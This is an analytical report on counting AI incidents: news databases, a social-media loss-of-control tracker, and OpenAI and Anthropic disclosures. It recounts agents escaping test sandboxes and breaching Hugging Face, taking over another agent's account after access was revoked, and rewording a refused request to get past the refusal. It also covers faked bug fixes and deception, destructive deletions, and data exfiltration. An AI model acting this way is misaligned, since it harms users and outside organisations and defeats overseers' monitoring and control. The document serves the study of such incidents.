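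The AIID keeps some dangers that have not yet caused harm in a separate collection of "issues", and the OECD's definition of a hazard is broad enough to include a blocked attempt. But the OECD's hazards also include public warnings about AI, so their number is no better a measure of catastrophic risk than the number of incidents. Someone looking for precursors to a catastrophe would have to read the entries one by one. Even then, the most important cases may be known only to the companies involved.

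### What the databases do well

Sean McGregor, the founder of the AIID, began work on it in 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he compares the database to the accident records that helped make flying safe. Researchers, journalists and standards bodies now use it, and the OECD built its common reporting framework for AI incidents partly on the AIID's work.

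McGregor hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incidents, but after eight years they have not done so on the scale he wanted. He thinks the main obstacle for companies is legal. A frank internal account of how a product hurt someone would help the victim's lawyers as well as the engineers trying to prevent a recurrence. Until that changes, a public record built from news reports may be the only one available for many kinds of harm.

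He also calls the AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". That is hard to reconcile with the guide he co-wrote a few months later, which describes the database as strongest when used as a map of documented events and public claims, and weakest when used as a statistical census. The guide's description is better. A single well-documented entry can reveal a hazard even if many similar cases are missing, as with hospital incident reports.

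Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for the security of AI agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, including cases in which agents ran destructive commands or published something without being asked. An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 tests and still delete its owner's files when no one is attacking it.

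## Loss-of-control reports collected from social media

Journalists are unlikely to hear about an AI agent that deletes a programmer's files and then denies it, but the programmer may post a screenshot on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects such posts through its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, almost double June's total, and more than 1,600 for the year to late August. These appear to be the latest figures the Observatory has released.

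Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes one of the cases. An Australian gym member used OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents. The agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular morning class to get its user a place, apparently without the user's knowledge. It later apologised but could not restore the stranger's position.

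### How a post becomes an incident

Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre set out the method in *Scheming in the wild* in April 2026. They looked for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users do not share. They also include "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction or concealing something for no evident purpose. An event can count as an incident under their definition even if it harmed nobody.

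The search selects posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. It uses more than 1,000 keywords, mostly variations on 175 base terms such as "lie", "delete" and "without permission". The terms for alarm include "yikes" and a skull emoji.

A cheap language model then discards posts that are clearly unrelated to scheming and keeps the doubtful ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the remaining posts, including text in screenshots, and scores each from 0 to 9. The researchers take the posts that score at least 5, remove experiments, merge duplicates, and count the rest as incidents.

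| Stage | 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

A score of 5 means that a transcript or screenshot clearly shows the behaviour, and that something related to scheming is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The evidence may still be partial, or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. If the researchers had required a score of at least 6, they would have counted 182 incidents.

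No incident scored 9, and the only one to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. After a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

The 0–9 score reflects both how serious the behaviour was and how well it was documented, so it is not a measure of danger. The model is instructed to score a well-documented minor incident above a dramatic claim without evidence. Harm is rated on a separate scale. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory places a growing share of incidents in its higher severity classes because of the degree of deception or misalignment. If those classes come from the 0–9 score, the share could also grow if users post fuller transcripts.

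Merging duplicates matters because some stories spread widely. The researchers counted 112 posts about an OpenClaw agent that deleted somebody's emails as a single incident. Their software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers reviewed each group of three or more posts with help from Claude.

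That review sometimes went wrong. The researchers counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents. By their own descriptions, two were about the same deleted database, two about the same wiped codebase, and the fifth listed failures of several tools. The database deletion also looks like one that Fortune covered in July 2025, months before the collection began. A few extra entries barely change a total of 698, but they show that the Observatory can record an old event as a new incident when someone posts about it again.

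### What the accuracy check covered

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, the highest of nine models.

This is respectable, but the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were interested in. In actual use, only about one in 200 posts that reach the model scores 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a passing score to one irrelevant post in 500, it would produce about 370 false reports, or two fifths of the 895. A test on 52 posts cannot rule this out, because by the rule of three, even a perfect result on 52 irrelevant posts would be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

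Such errors would inflate the total but probably not its growth. If the error rate stayed constant, false reports would grow only as fast as the number of posts the model processes, which grew much more slowly than the number of incidents.

Fake reports are harder to assess. A link to a shared chat shows what the AI system produced, but anyone can doctor a screenshot. The researchers told the model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible evidence, but this will not catch a careful forgery. They suggest contacting the people who posted the reports as a further check.

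### A fivefold rise, then a fall

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days of their study and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. To check whether people were just talking more about AI, they compared this increase with the growth of two other counts from X. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of 1.7, so incidents per filtered post nearly tripled. The number of posts combining AI with any negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3.

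They also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and estimated growth of about 47% a month. When they controlled for the two other counts, the estimate fell to roughly 27%. General chatter about AI therefore explains some of the rise but not most of it.

However, neither comparison measures how much people used AI agents. A programmer who switches from a chatbot to an agent can start posting about deleted files and ignored stop commands even if agents are no more prone to such behaviour than before. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and during the study OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released models better suited to working as agents. The researchers acknowledge that wider use, more capable models, and changes in reporting and in the models' behaviour could all have contributed.

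The summer figures also look less dramatic when compared with the winter ones. The last 32 days of the study averaged ten incidents a day, about the same rate as July's total of just over 300. July may well have been the highest calendar month, but the rate had hardly grown since early March. If it had grown by 47% a month since then, July would have had around 1,900 incidents.

June's count of roughly 160 incidents was unusually low. The average for 2026 was at least 200 a month, so July's count was at most about one and a half times the average. If the method stayed the same, the daily count had roughly halved between early March and June. Anyone who takes the doubling in July as a sign that AI became more dangerous should also take the earlier halving as a sign that it became safer. Few people would, since they could easily think of other reasons for the fall, such as users no longer bothering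 to post about deleted folders.

### What could have doubled the count in July

The difference between 160 and 300 is too large to be chance if people mostly post independently of each other. Several changes could explain it.

More people may have been using agents. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded ones were designed for unconstrained environments. A long trend like this would not normally double in a month, but June was unusual. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to X-Risk Daily (2026). Lawfare later reported that Anthropic had withdrawn both models and restored them on 1 July.

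Some of the July increase could therefore be a return to normal use. The Observatory could check this because its software records which model each post mentions. If the return of Anthropic's models caused the rise, the additional incidents should mostly involve those models and begin in the first days of July. But people may have switched to other agents in June, in which case total use would hardly have dipped. Daily figures on agent use from the companies would show whether it did.

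The same users may instead have given their agents more freedom. If a programmer stops approving each command and lets an agent work overnight, the agent can do far more damage before anyone checks. Incidents per user would then rise while the number of users stayed flat. To detect this, researchers would need to know how many actions agents take and how many a person approves. Of the explanations that do not involve worse model behavior, this one should worry people most, because the additional incidents would be real and the agents would have more opportunity to cause serious harm.

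Publicity may also have increased the number of reports. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a security breach caused by an OpenAI system under test, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* describes similar admissions that Anthropic and Meta made afterwards. A user who had dismissed an agent's odd behaviour in June might have posted about it after reading such news.

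The Observatory could test this explanation with its daily counts. If the June rate of about five incidents a day had continued until 15 July, the rest of the month would have needed about 14 a day to reach the total. If the rise started on 1 July, the breach cannot explain its early part. Researchers should also compare 16 July with dates when nothing happened, because similar jumps appeared around sham dates in the study of drug alerts.

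The way posts are collected and scored could also have changed. X can alter what its search returns, and the Observatory has to update its keywords as companies release new models. The published list includes "opus" and "sonnet", for example, but not "fable" or "mythos", so the search would miss a post that mentioned Fable but used no other term for AI. Adding those words in July would have raised the count. Replacing the model that scores the posts could have an even larger effect, because so many incidents score exactly at the threshold. Running the same search and the same scoring model on both months would show whether the doubling remains.

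Finally, people may imitate posts that attract attention. They can provoke an agent into misbehaving, leave the provocation out of the screenshot, or invent the whole exchange. The Observatory could check whether posts with links to shared chats have also become more common, and ask a random sample of users for their full logs. The logs would be the better test, because shared links are of limited use for agents that run on a user's own computer.

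The Centre also campaigns for governments to require this kind of monitoring, so it stands to benefit if its figures attract attention. But it published its method in unusual detail. If it also released daily counts each month, broken down by model, score and type of evidence, outsiders could run several of these tests.

### How much of the doubling could remain

For the Observatory's count, exposure is the use of AI agents, and the reporting fraction is the share of incidents that users notice and post about on X in a form the Observatory's software accepts.

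This table uses 160 incidents for June and 304 for July, an increase by a factor of 1.9. Its first two columns are hypothetical because nobody has measured the growth in use or in the fraction of incidents that get reported.

| Growth in agent use (hypothetical) | Change in reporting fraction (hypothetical) | Implied change in incidents per use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | +90% |
| +15% | −10% | +84% |
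| +15% | +10% | +50% |
| +25% | +25% | +22% |
| +30% | +50% | −3% |

In the fourth row, for example, use and reporting together multiply the count by 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. Dividing 1.9 by 1.56 gives 1.22, so agents misbehaved 22% more often per use.

Growth in use of 10–25% in a month is plausible. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew by about 14% a month over the winter, though this measures discussion rather than use. A 50% jump in the fraction of incidents reported would be large for an ordinary month, but a widely reported breach in July could have caused one. Strong but not absurd assumptions about use and reporting could therefore explain the whole doubling, while moderate ones leave an increase of 20–50% unexplained.

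Even in the last row, 27% more incidents occurred in July than in June, because more people were using agents.

All use counts equally in the table. If agents performed longer tasks in July, the increase per action would be smaller than the increase per use.

### The case for treating these incidents as precursors

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs found no catastrophic incidents. They argue for monitoring minor ones because a severe loss of control would probably involve the same kinds of behaviour. An AI system that escaped human control would have to disregard instructions, get round safeguards and hide what it was doing, and their collection contains examples of each.

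In one post, an agent took over another agent's account to continue posting on the chat service Discord after an operator revoked its access. In another, Google's Gemini was allowed only to plan software changes, but it reportedly started a second agent that had permission to make them. In a third, Gemini refused to transcribe a video, and Claude Code then rewrote the request as an aid for people with hearing impairments.

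The researchers argue that the harm from such behaviour depends on what people entrust to the agents. An agent that will bypass a block on deleting files might also bypass restrictions when managing a power grid. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, they describe the incidents as "precisely the precursor behaviors" that could develop into a loss-of-control emergency. They compare their work to reporting near misses in aviation.

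Most incidents did no significant harm, according to the Observatory, but some did substantial harm. Claude Code deleted the infrastructure of a service that held two and a half years of students' work. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to someone who had asked for a tiny amount, and the currency's price fell by 60%. Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and rebuild an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

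### The case against

The larger accidents are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers say that the deleted infrastructure and the cryptocurrency transfer could have resulted from misunderstood instructions or a failure to anticipate consequences. More capable models may be less likely to misread a command and wipe the wrong drive. A single total combines such mistakes with cases where an agent hides what it did in order to finish a task, which is a different problem that greater capability could make worse.

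The evidence of intent is also often poor. In several cases the AI system "admitted" to deception after its user confronted it. One coding agent wrote that it had faked a bug fix "so you'd stop being angry". But a language model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it describes what caused the earlier output. The researchers similarly warn that the reasoning models display while they work does not always reflect how they reached their answers.

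These incidents are also far from catastrophic. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classifies cases by how badly they affect people, how many people they affect, and how hard they are to interrupt. It calls the mildest degree "deviation" and the most extreme "strict" loss of control. The gym booking affected one stranger, and the user could have switched the agent off.

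*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases from METR's own tests and company disclosures in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

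METR judges that some of the cases came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a copy of itself running without authorisation. Keeping one running against a determined effort to shut it down appeared well beyond the agents' abilities. These cases partly support the precursor argument, because some of the early steps had occurred. But the incidents did not test the later barriers, so a larger number of them would be little evidence of whether those barriers would hold. METR adds that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

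The loss-of-control incidents reported on social media meet few of the conditions for a useful warning. Some may share a cause with severe loss of control, but companies replace their models every few months, and users decide for themselves what to post. With the roof falls in mines, by contrast, the hazard, the site and the reporting rules stayed much the same.

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses such incidents without relying on totals. It proposes five warning levels. At level 1, researchers have seen a worrying behaviour only in experiments. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. On this scale, the first credible case of an agent evading a shutdown outside the laboratory matters more than another hundred reports of deleted folders. The Observatory is well suited to finding such cases, and its researchers report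 that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they found.

The count's greatest weakness is that it misses successful deception, because a user can post about an agent's lie only after discovering it. If agents became better at hiding their actions, the count could fall while the danger grew. METR concludes that routine monitoring of the agents' transcripts and logs could have caught all 44 of its cases. AI companies can do that monitoring, unlike people who search X, and the Observatory wants governments to require the companies to do it and to report serious incidents.

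## Incident figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers store transcripts of what their models do, so they can find incidents that no user would notice or post about. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly described only a handful of cases in which their models had escaped from a test or broken into another organisation's computers. On 26 September, Mills reported in Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

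The two numbers cover different kinds of event. The handful were mostly break-ins at real organisations, while the tens of thousands included failed attempts and misbehaviour that testers had deliberately provoked. Much of what came to light in September had happened months earlier.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test gave each AI agent a piece of software to break into and a hidden string of text to retrieve as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online, left each other messages, and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for solutions to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

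Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating but mistakenly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

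OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards on its customers' models or the software it uses elsewhere to monitor its models' reasoning. It later calculated that this software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was.

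Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The day before that announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described another incident, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### From a handful to tens of thousands

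OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

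Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, added 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after the Reuters story, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Outside researchers then found traces of the agents on a dozen more websites.

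OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour on 16 September, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Nine days later, according to a technology commentator's summary of press reports (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), the company disclosed dozens of incidents in which agents had sent data from its training and testing systems to outside websites, including 53 images that users had given to ChatGPT. The Axios story about tens of thousands of incidents appeared the next day.

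The figures of six, dozens and tens of thousands appeared within ten days, but they don't show a steep rise in incidents because they aren't comparable. OpenAI chose the six as examples, the dozens all involved data sent to outside websites, and the tens of thousands covered almost any behaviour that an outside evaluator would find problematic, at more than one company.

The dates of some individual events show how far disclosure lagged behind behaviour.

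| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude model enters an outside organisation's system | January 2026 | 9 September |
| First of the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents repeatedly access a United Nations data site | April to June | 26 September |
| OpenAI agents edit a teacher's chemistry wiki | May to July | About 9 September |
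| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July | 16–21 July |
| OpenAI agent escapes its test environment | 20 September | 26 September |

Four of the six incidents became public in September, but only one happened then. A chart by date of disclosure would show a surge in September, even though most of the incidents were spread over the first seven months of the year. More incidents from August and September may still be undiscovered.

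Some of the increase may still be real, because companies were running more capable agents on longer tasks. The best evidence of worsening behaviour comes from OpenAI's investigation of the breach. The company applied its monitoring software to the whole of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. Unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the test environment became more common as training went on. A larger number of runs should not explain that trend, because OpenAI looked at rates. Improved detection partway through the run should not explain it either, because OpenAI reviewed the run in retrospect. But the evidence covers a single training run, which OpenAI picked because something had gone wrong.

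### What the total combines

The tens of thousands of incidents came from internal tests and the real world, and included successful and unsuccessful attempts to get past safeguards. Some came from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Most caused no known harm. Mills attributes all this to unnamed sources and gives no breakdown, so readers can't tell from the report whether 100 or 10,000 of the incidents happened outside a test.

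A few known cases show how different the events in such a total can be. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it.

| Case | Setting | Outcome | Provoked? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of Hugging Face | Security test | Succeeded | Partly: OpenAI asked for hacking, but not of a real company |
| Claude Opus 5.5 tries to leave a sandbox | Adversarial test | Attempts | Yes: the task could not be solved inside the sandbox |
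| GPT-5.6 Sol deletes users' files and databases | Ordinary use | Data lost | No |
| Agents try to hack a US Department of Education website | Unclear | Failed | Unclear |

The third case comes from OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a single entry that covers data losses by users around the world. The fourth comes from Transluce, a company that evaluates AI systems. Condon (2026) reported that the agents that probed US government sites appeared to be OpenAI's, but that OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

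An event that happens in a test can still be serious, and the most serious known incident began in one. But the number of incidents recorded in tests depends on how much a company tests. If Anthropic cancelled half of its red-teaming, it would record fewer incidents and know less about its models.

Failed attempts are even harder to interpret, because their number can rise when a sandbox improves. Suppose an agent tries to reach the internet through an obvious hole in its sandbox and gets out on its first try, so the company records one attempt. After engineers close the hole, the next agent tries 20 other routes and fails each time. If the company counts every try, the number of attempts has risen from one to 20.

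The incidents also differ in how much people provoked them. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) pointed out that the models had hacked real systems while trying to complete tests that people had given them, with safeguards deliberately relaxed. In the cases from Anthropic's records, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, so it could have mistaken a real company's server for part of the exercise. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of bad intentions than the breach of Hugging Face, where some agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised and continued anyway.

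The companies also have to decide what counts as one incident. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* notes that Anthropic's first three incidents spanned six test runs. The breach of Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents but usually counts as one incident. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Counting each request as an incident would add tens of thousands to the total.

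### Small rates, enormous numbers of runs

Anthropic and other companies conduct at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, according to Mills's sources, so even a small percentage of bad runs can amount to tens of thousands of incidents. If a company halved its model's rate of misbehaviour but ran four times as many tests, the number of incidents would double.

| | Test runs | Share with misbehaviour | Incidents |
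| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| New model | 800,000 | 2.5% | 20,000 |

The number of incidents doubles even though the new model is half as likely to misbehave in any given run. This pattern tends to appear when a company tests more before releasing a more capable model, as one would hope.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of an even larger set of records, roughly 481 million transcripts, after the company's July disclosure. The search found only four cases as severe as unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and Anthropic already knew about all four. But if one transcript in 10,000 contained something that an outside evaluator would call problematic, the same records would contain about 48,000 incidents. Either count could be accurate, depending on how severe something must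 be to count as an incident.

Dividing by the number of transcripts doesn't produce a reliable rate either. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. Four incidents in 481 million is one per 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 without Claude becoming any safer, mainly because Anthropic added huge numbers of transcripts from other kinds of work, including logs of subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates parts of a task.

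### Rates on a fixed test

A more informative figure is the percentage of runs in which a model misbehaves when a company repeats the same test many times. In one set of experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. The number of attempts would grow with more runs, but the percentage should stay about the same, so Anthropic could repeat the experiments on its next model and compare the percentages.

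The comparison would still need enough runs. With 1,000 runs per model, a fall in the rate from 1.5% to 1% would mean a drop from 15 attempts to 10, which could easily be chance.

Rates from different tests are not comparable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 35%. This does not show that Mythos 5 is 14 times as dangerous as Opus 5.5, because the tests differed. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, while the researchers testing Opus 5.5 set a task that the model could solve only by escaping. AISI's test counted a wide range of unsanctioned actions, and the Opus 5.5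 test counted only attempts to escape.

AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in these tests. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives later models less opportunity to affect outsiders, so a lower figure next year may be due more to the change in the test than to any difference in the models.

The set-up of a test can greatly change the measured rate of misbehaviour. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around the hacking test, first in the original set-up and then with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower in the second set-up. A rate of 1% in the laboratory might therefore correspond to less than 0.01% in the product, although people use the product far more often than researchers run the test. Agents that spent more effort reasoning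 about a task were also more likely to join in the misbehaviour, so a company could lower its rate by testing agents at a lower level of reasoning effort.

Such rates leave out other things that matter for a catastrophe. A 1.5% rate of attempted escapes doesn't measure how many attempts would succeed against a well-built sandbox, or what the model would do once out. It also covers only behaviour the test's designers thought of. In May 2026, a test of how often a single agent tries to escape would probably have missed the possibility that many agents working on separate tasks would start helping each other.

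### What the companies' searches could miss

Anthropic's first search in July missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for the evaluation group METR, and found the fourth incident. An early version of a Claude model had got into a real organisation's system in January, and Anthropic did not find out for about seven months.

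In the larger search, software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but weak evidence of how many it would miss. If it could detect only three quarters of such incidents, it would still have about a one in three chance of finding all four. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may be better at detecting incidents of that type than others. A search for signs of internet access will also miss a model that sabotages its work without going online.

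OpenAI improved its monitoring software after the breach, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour. It now also requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. Both changes should raise the number of incidents that OpenAI detects, even if its models behave as before. Anyone comparing the second half of 2026 with the first would have to allow for this.

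The time between an incident and its discovery may be a better sign of progress than the number of incidents. Before the breach of Hugging Face, an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, but OpenAI did not stop the tests for good until 19 July. When an agent escaped on 20 September, the company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to press reports summarised by Parekh. Staff took at least two more hours to stop the training. In August OpenAI had said that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert belonged in that category, detection had improved a great deal but the response was still too slow. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the delay can't be measured for incidents that nobody has discovered.

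### Banned accounts and misuse reports

Both companies also regularly publish figures on misuse, such as how many accounts they have banned and how many reports they have sent to child-protection authorities. These figures reflect what people tried to do with the models, and they depend heavily on how much effort the companies put into detecting misuse.

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, and the company's software catches 20% of them, so the company bans 2,000 accounts. The next year, 8,000 people try the same thing, but better software catches 60%, so the company bans 4,800. The number of fraudsters has fallen by a fifth, but the number of bans has more than doubled. If banned fraudsters open new accounts and the company bans some of them again, the number of bans will rise further without any additional fraudsters.

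A fall in the number of banned accounts is just as ambiguous as a rise. The company may have deterred people, loosened its rules, or stopped detecting fraudsters who learned to phrase their requests more carefully. A banned spammer also counts the same as someone banned for seeking help with a biological weapon.

Companies could avoid part of this problem by estimating how common misuse is instead of counting how often they act on it. They could draw a random sample of conversations, have people or a reliable model grade them, and publish the share that broke the rules. That share would not rise just because the company banned more people. OpenAI's estimate of the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning is closer to this kind of figure. Random samples work well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If one conversation in ten million involved a serious attempt to build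 a weapon, a sample of 100,000 would almost certainly contain none.

### What companies tell investors

Another way to check what companies disclose is to read their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must describe their *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and they can be legally liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with AI incidents in the three main news-based databases.

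The researchers started with 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, they had filings by the company involved from both before and after. They sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and checked whether each incident belonged to a type the company had mentioned.

In half of the cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. The filings covered 67% of incidents in which an AI system failed or was attacked, but only 2% of those that harmed society more broadly, for example by damaging the news media. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Google's parent company Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type.

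The share of incidents that the filings missed falls to 42% with seven broad risk categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a mention of any AI harm counts as coverage. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Much of this gap is compatible with the law, since harm to a newspaper in Turkey may not matter to Alphabet's shareholders. The study shows that investor filings are a poor source for counting incidents, but it doesn't show that companies hid half of them. It covers companies registered with the SEC, such as Alphabet and Meta, and others may behave differently.

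Companies can mention more risks in their filings even if the risks haven't grown. The share of large American companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to a survey that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. Companies that disclosed cyber risks were once more likely to suffer a breach later, but this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to mention such risks whether or not they were especially exposed. If every company includes the same paragraph about AI agents, investors will no longer be able to use it to judge which companies are careful.

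### Why a careful company may look worse

A company that discloses an incident risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and if it stays silent, outsiders may never find out. OpenAI's handling of the German wiki shows that a narrow definition of an incident can have the same effect as concealment. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI treated the breach of Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it quickly, but regarded the wiki as another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

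OpenAI's explanation may be sincere. Its staff had described similar behaviour before, and the wiki may have looked minor to people dealing with a break-in at another company. But a company that decides for itself which incidents only repeat known behaviour can keep its published total low indefinitely. The framework OpenAI published in September is an improvement, although it is voluntary and OpenAI still applies it to its own records.

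A careful company can look worse than a careless one. Anthropic's public record got worse because the company searched its transcripts, found break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed, and announced them. A competitor that never looked would have had nothing to announce. In its July disclosure, Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Those that do can expect bad publicity, much as the better-led hospital wards in Edmondson's study recorded more errors.

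Comparing two AI companies by incident count could therefore rank the safer one lower. A regulator who punished the company with more reported incidents would give both a reason to search less for incidents, the same mistake as paying refinery managers for low injury rates.

Companies that conceal incidents or fail to look for them report lower totals, which distorts such comparisons. A low figure from a company that has not explained how it searched is therefore almost worthless as evidence of safety. A high figure is evidence that the company has looked, but it is little help in judging how dangerous the company's models are.

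Outsiders can partly check a company's disclosures. Agents that reach the internet leave traces on other people's websites, such as the nearly 30 edits to the chemistry wiki. Researchers could look for such episodes independently and check what share of them was already on the company's list. Like comparing hospital incident reports with patient records, this would give a rough estimate of the reporting fraction for incidents of this kind. It would not work for misbehaviour inside a company's own network, where the agents that breached Hugging Face had been exchanging messages for weeks before they reached anyone else's systems. To check for that, an outside group would need the company's permission to read its internal records.

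## Incidents that companies must report by law

Companies can refuse to let outsiders read their internal records, but some laws require them to report serious incidents. California and the European Union already impose this requirement on developers of the most capable models, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. These laws could produce a count that depends less on journalists, social media users or companies' goodwill.

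The number of incidents reported under these laws depends on how each law defines an incident. California said the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### What California's law covers

*California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but all developers of such models must report *critical safety incidents*, of which the law recognises four kinds.

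| Event | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Actual harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour |

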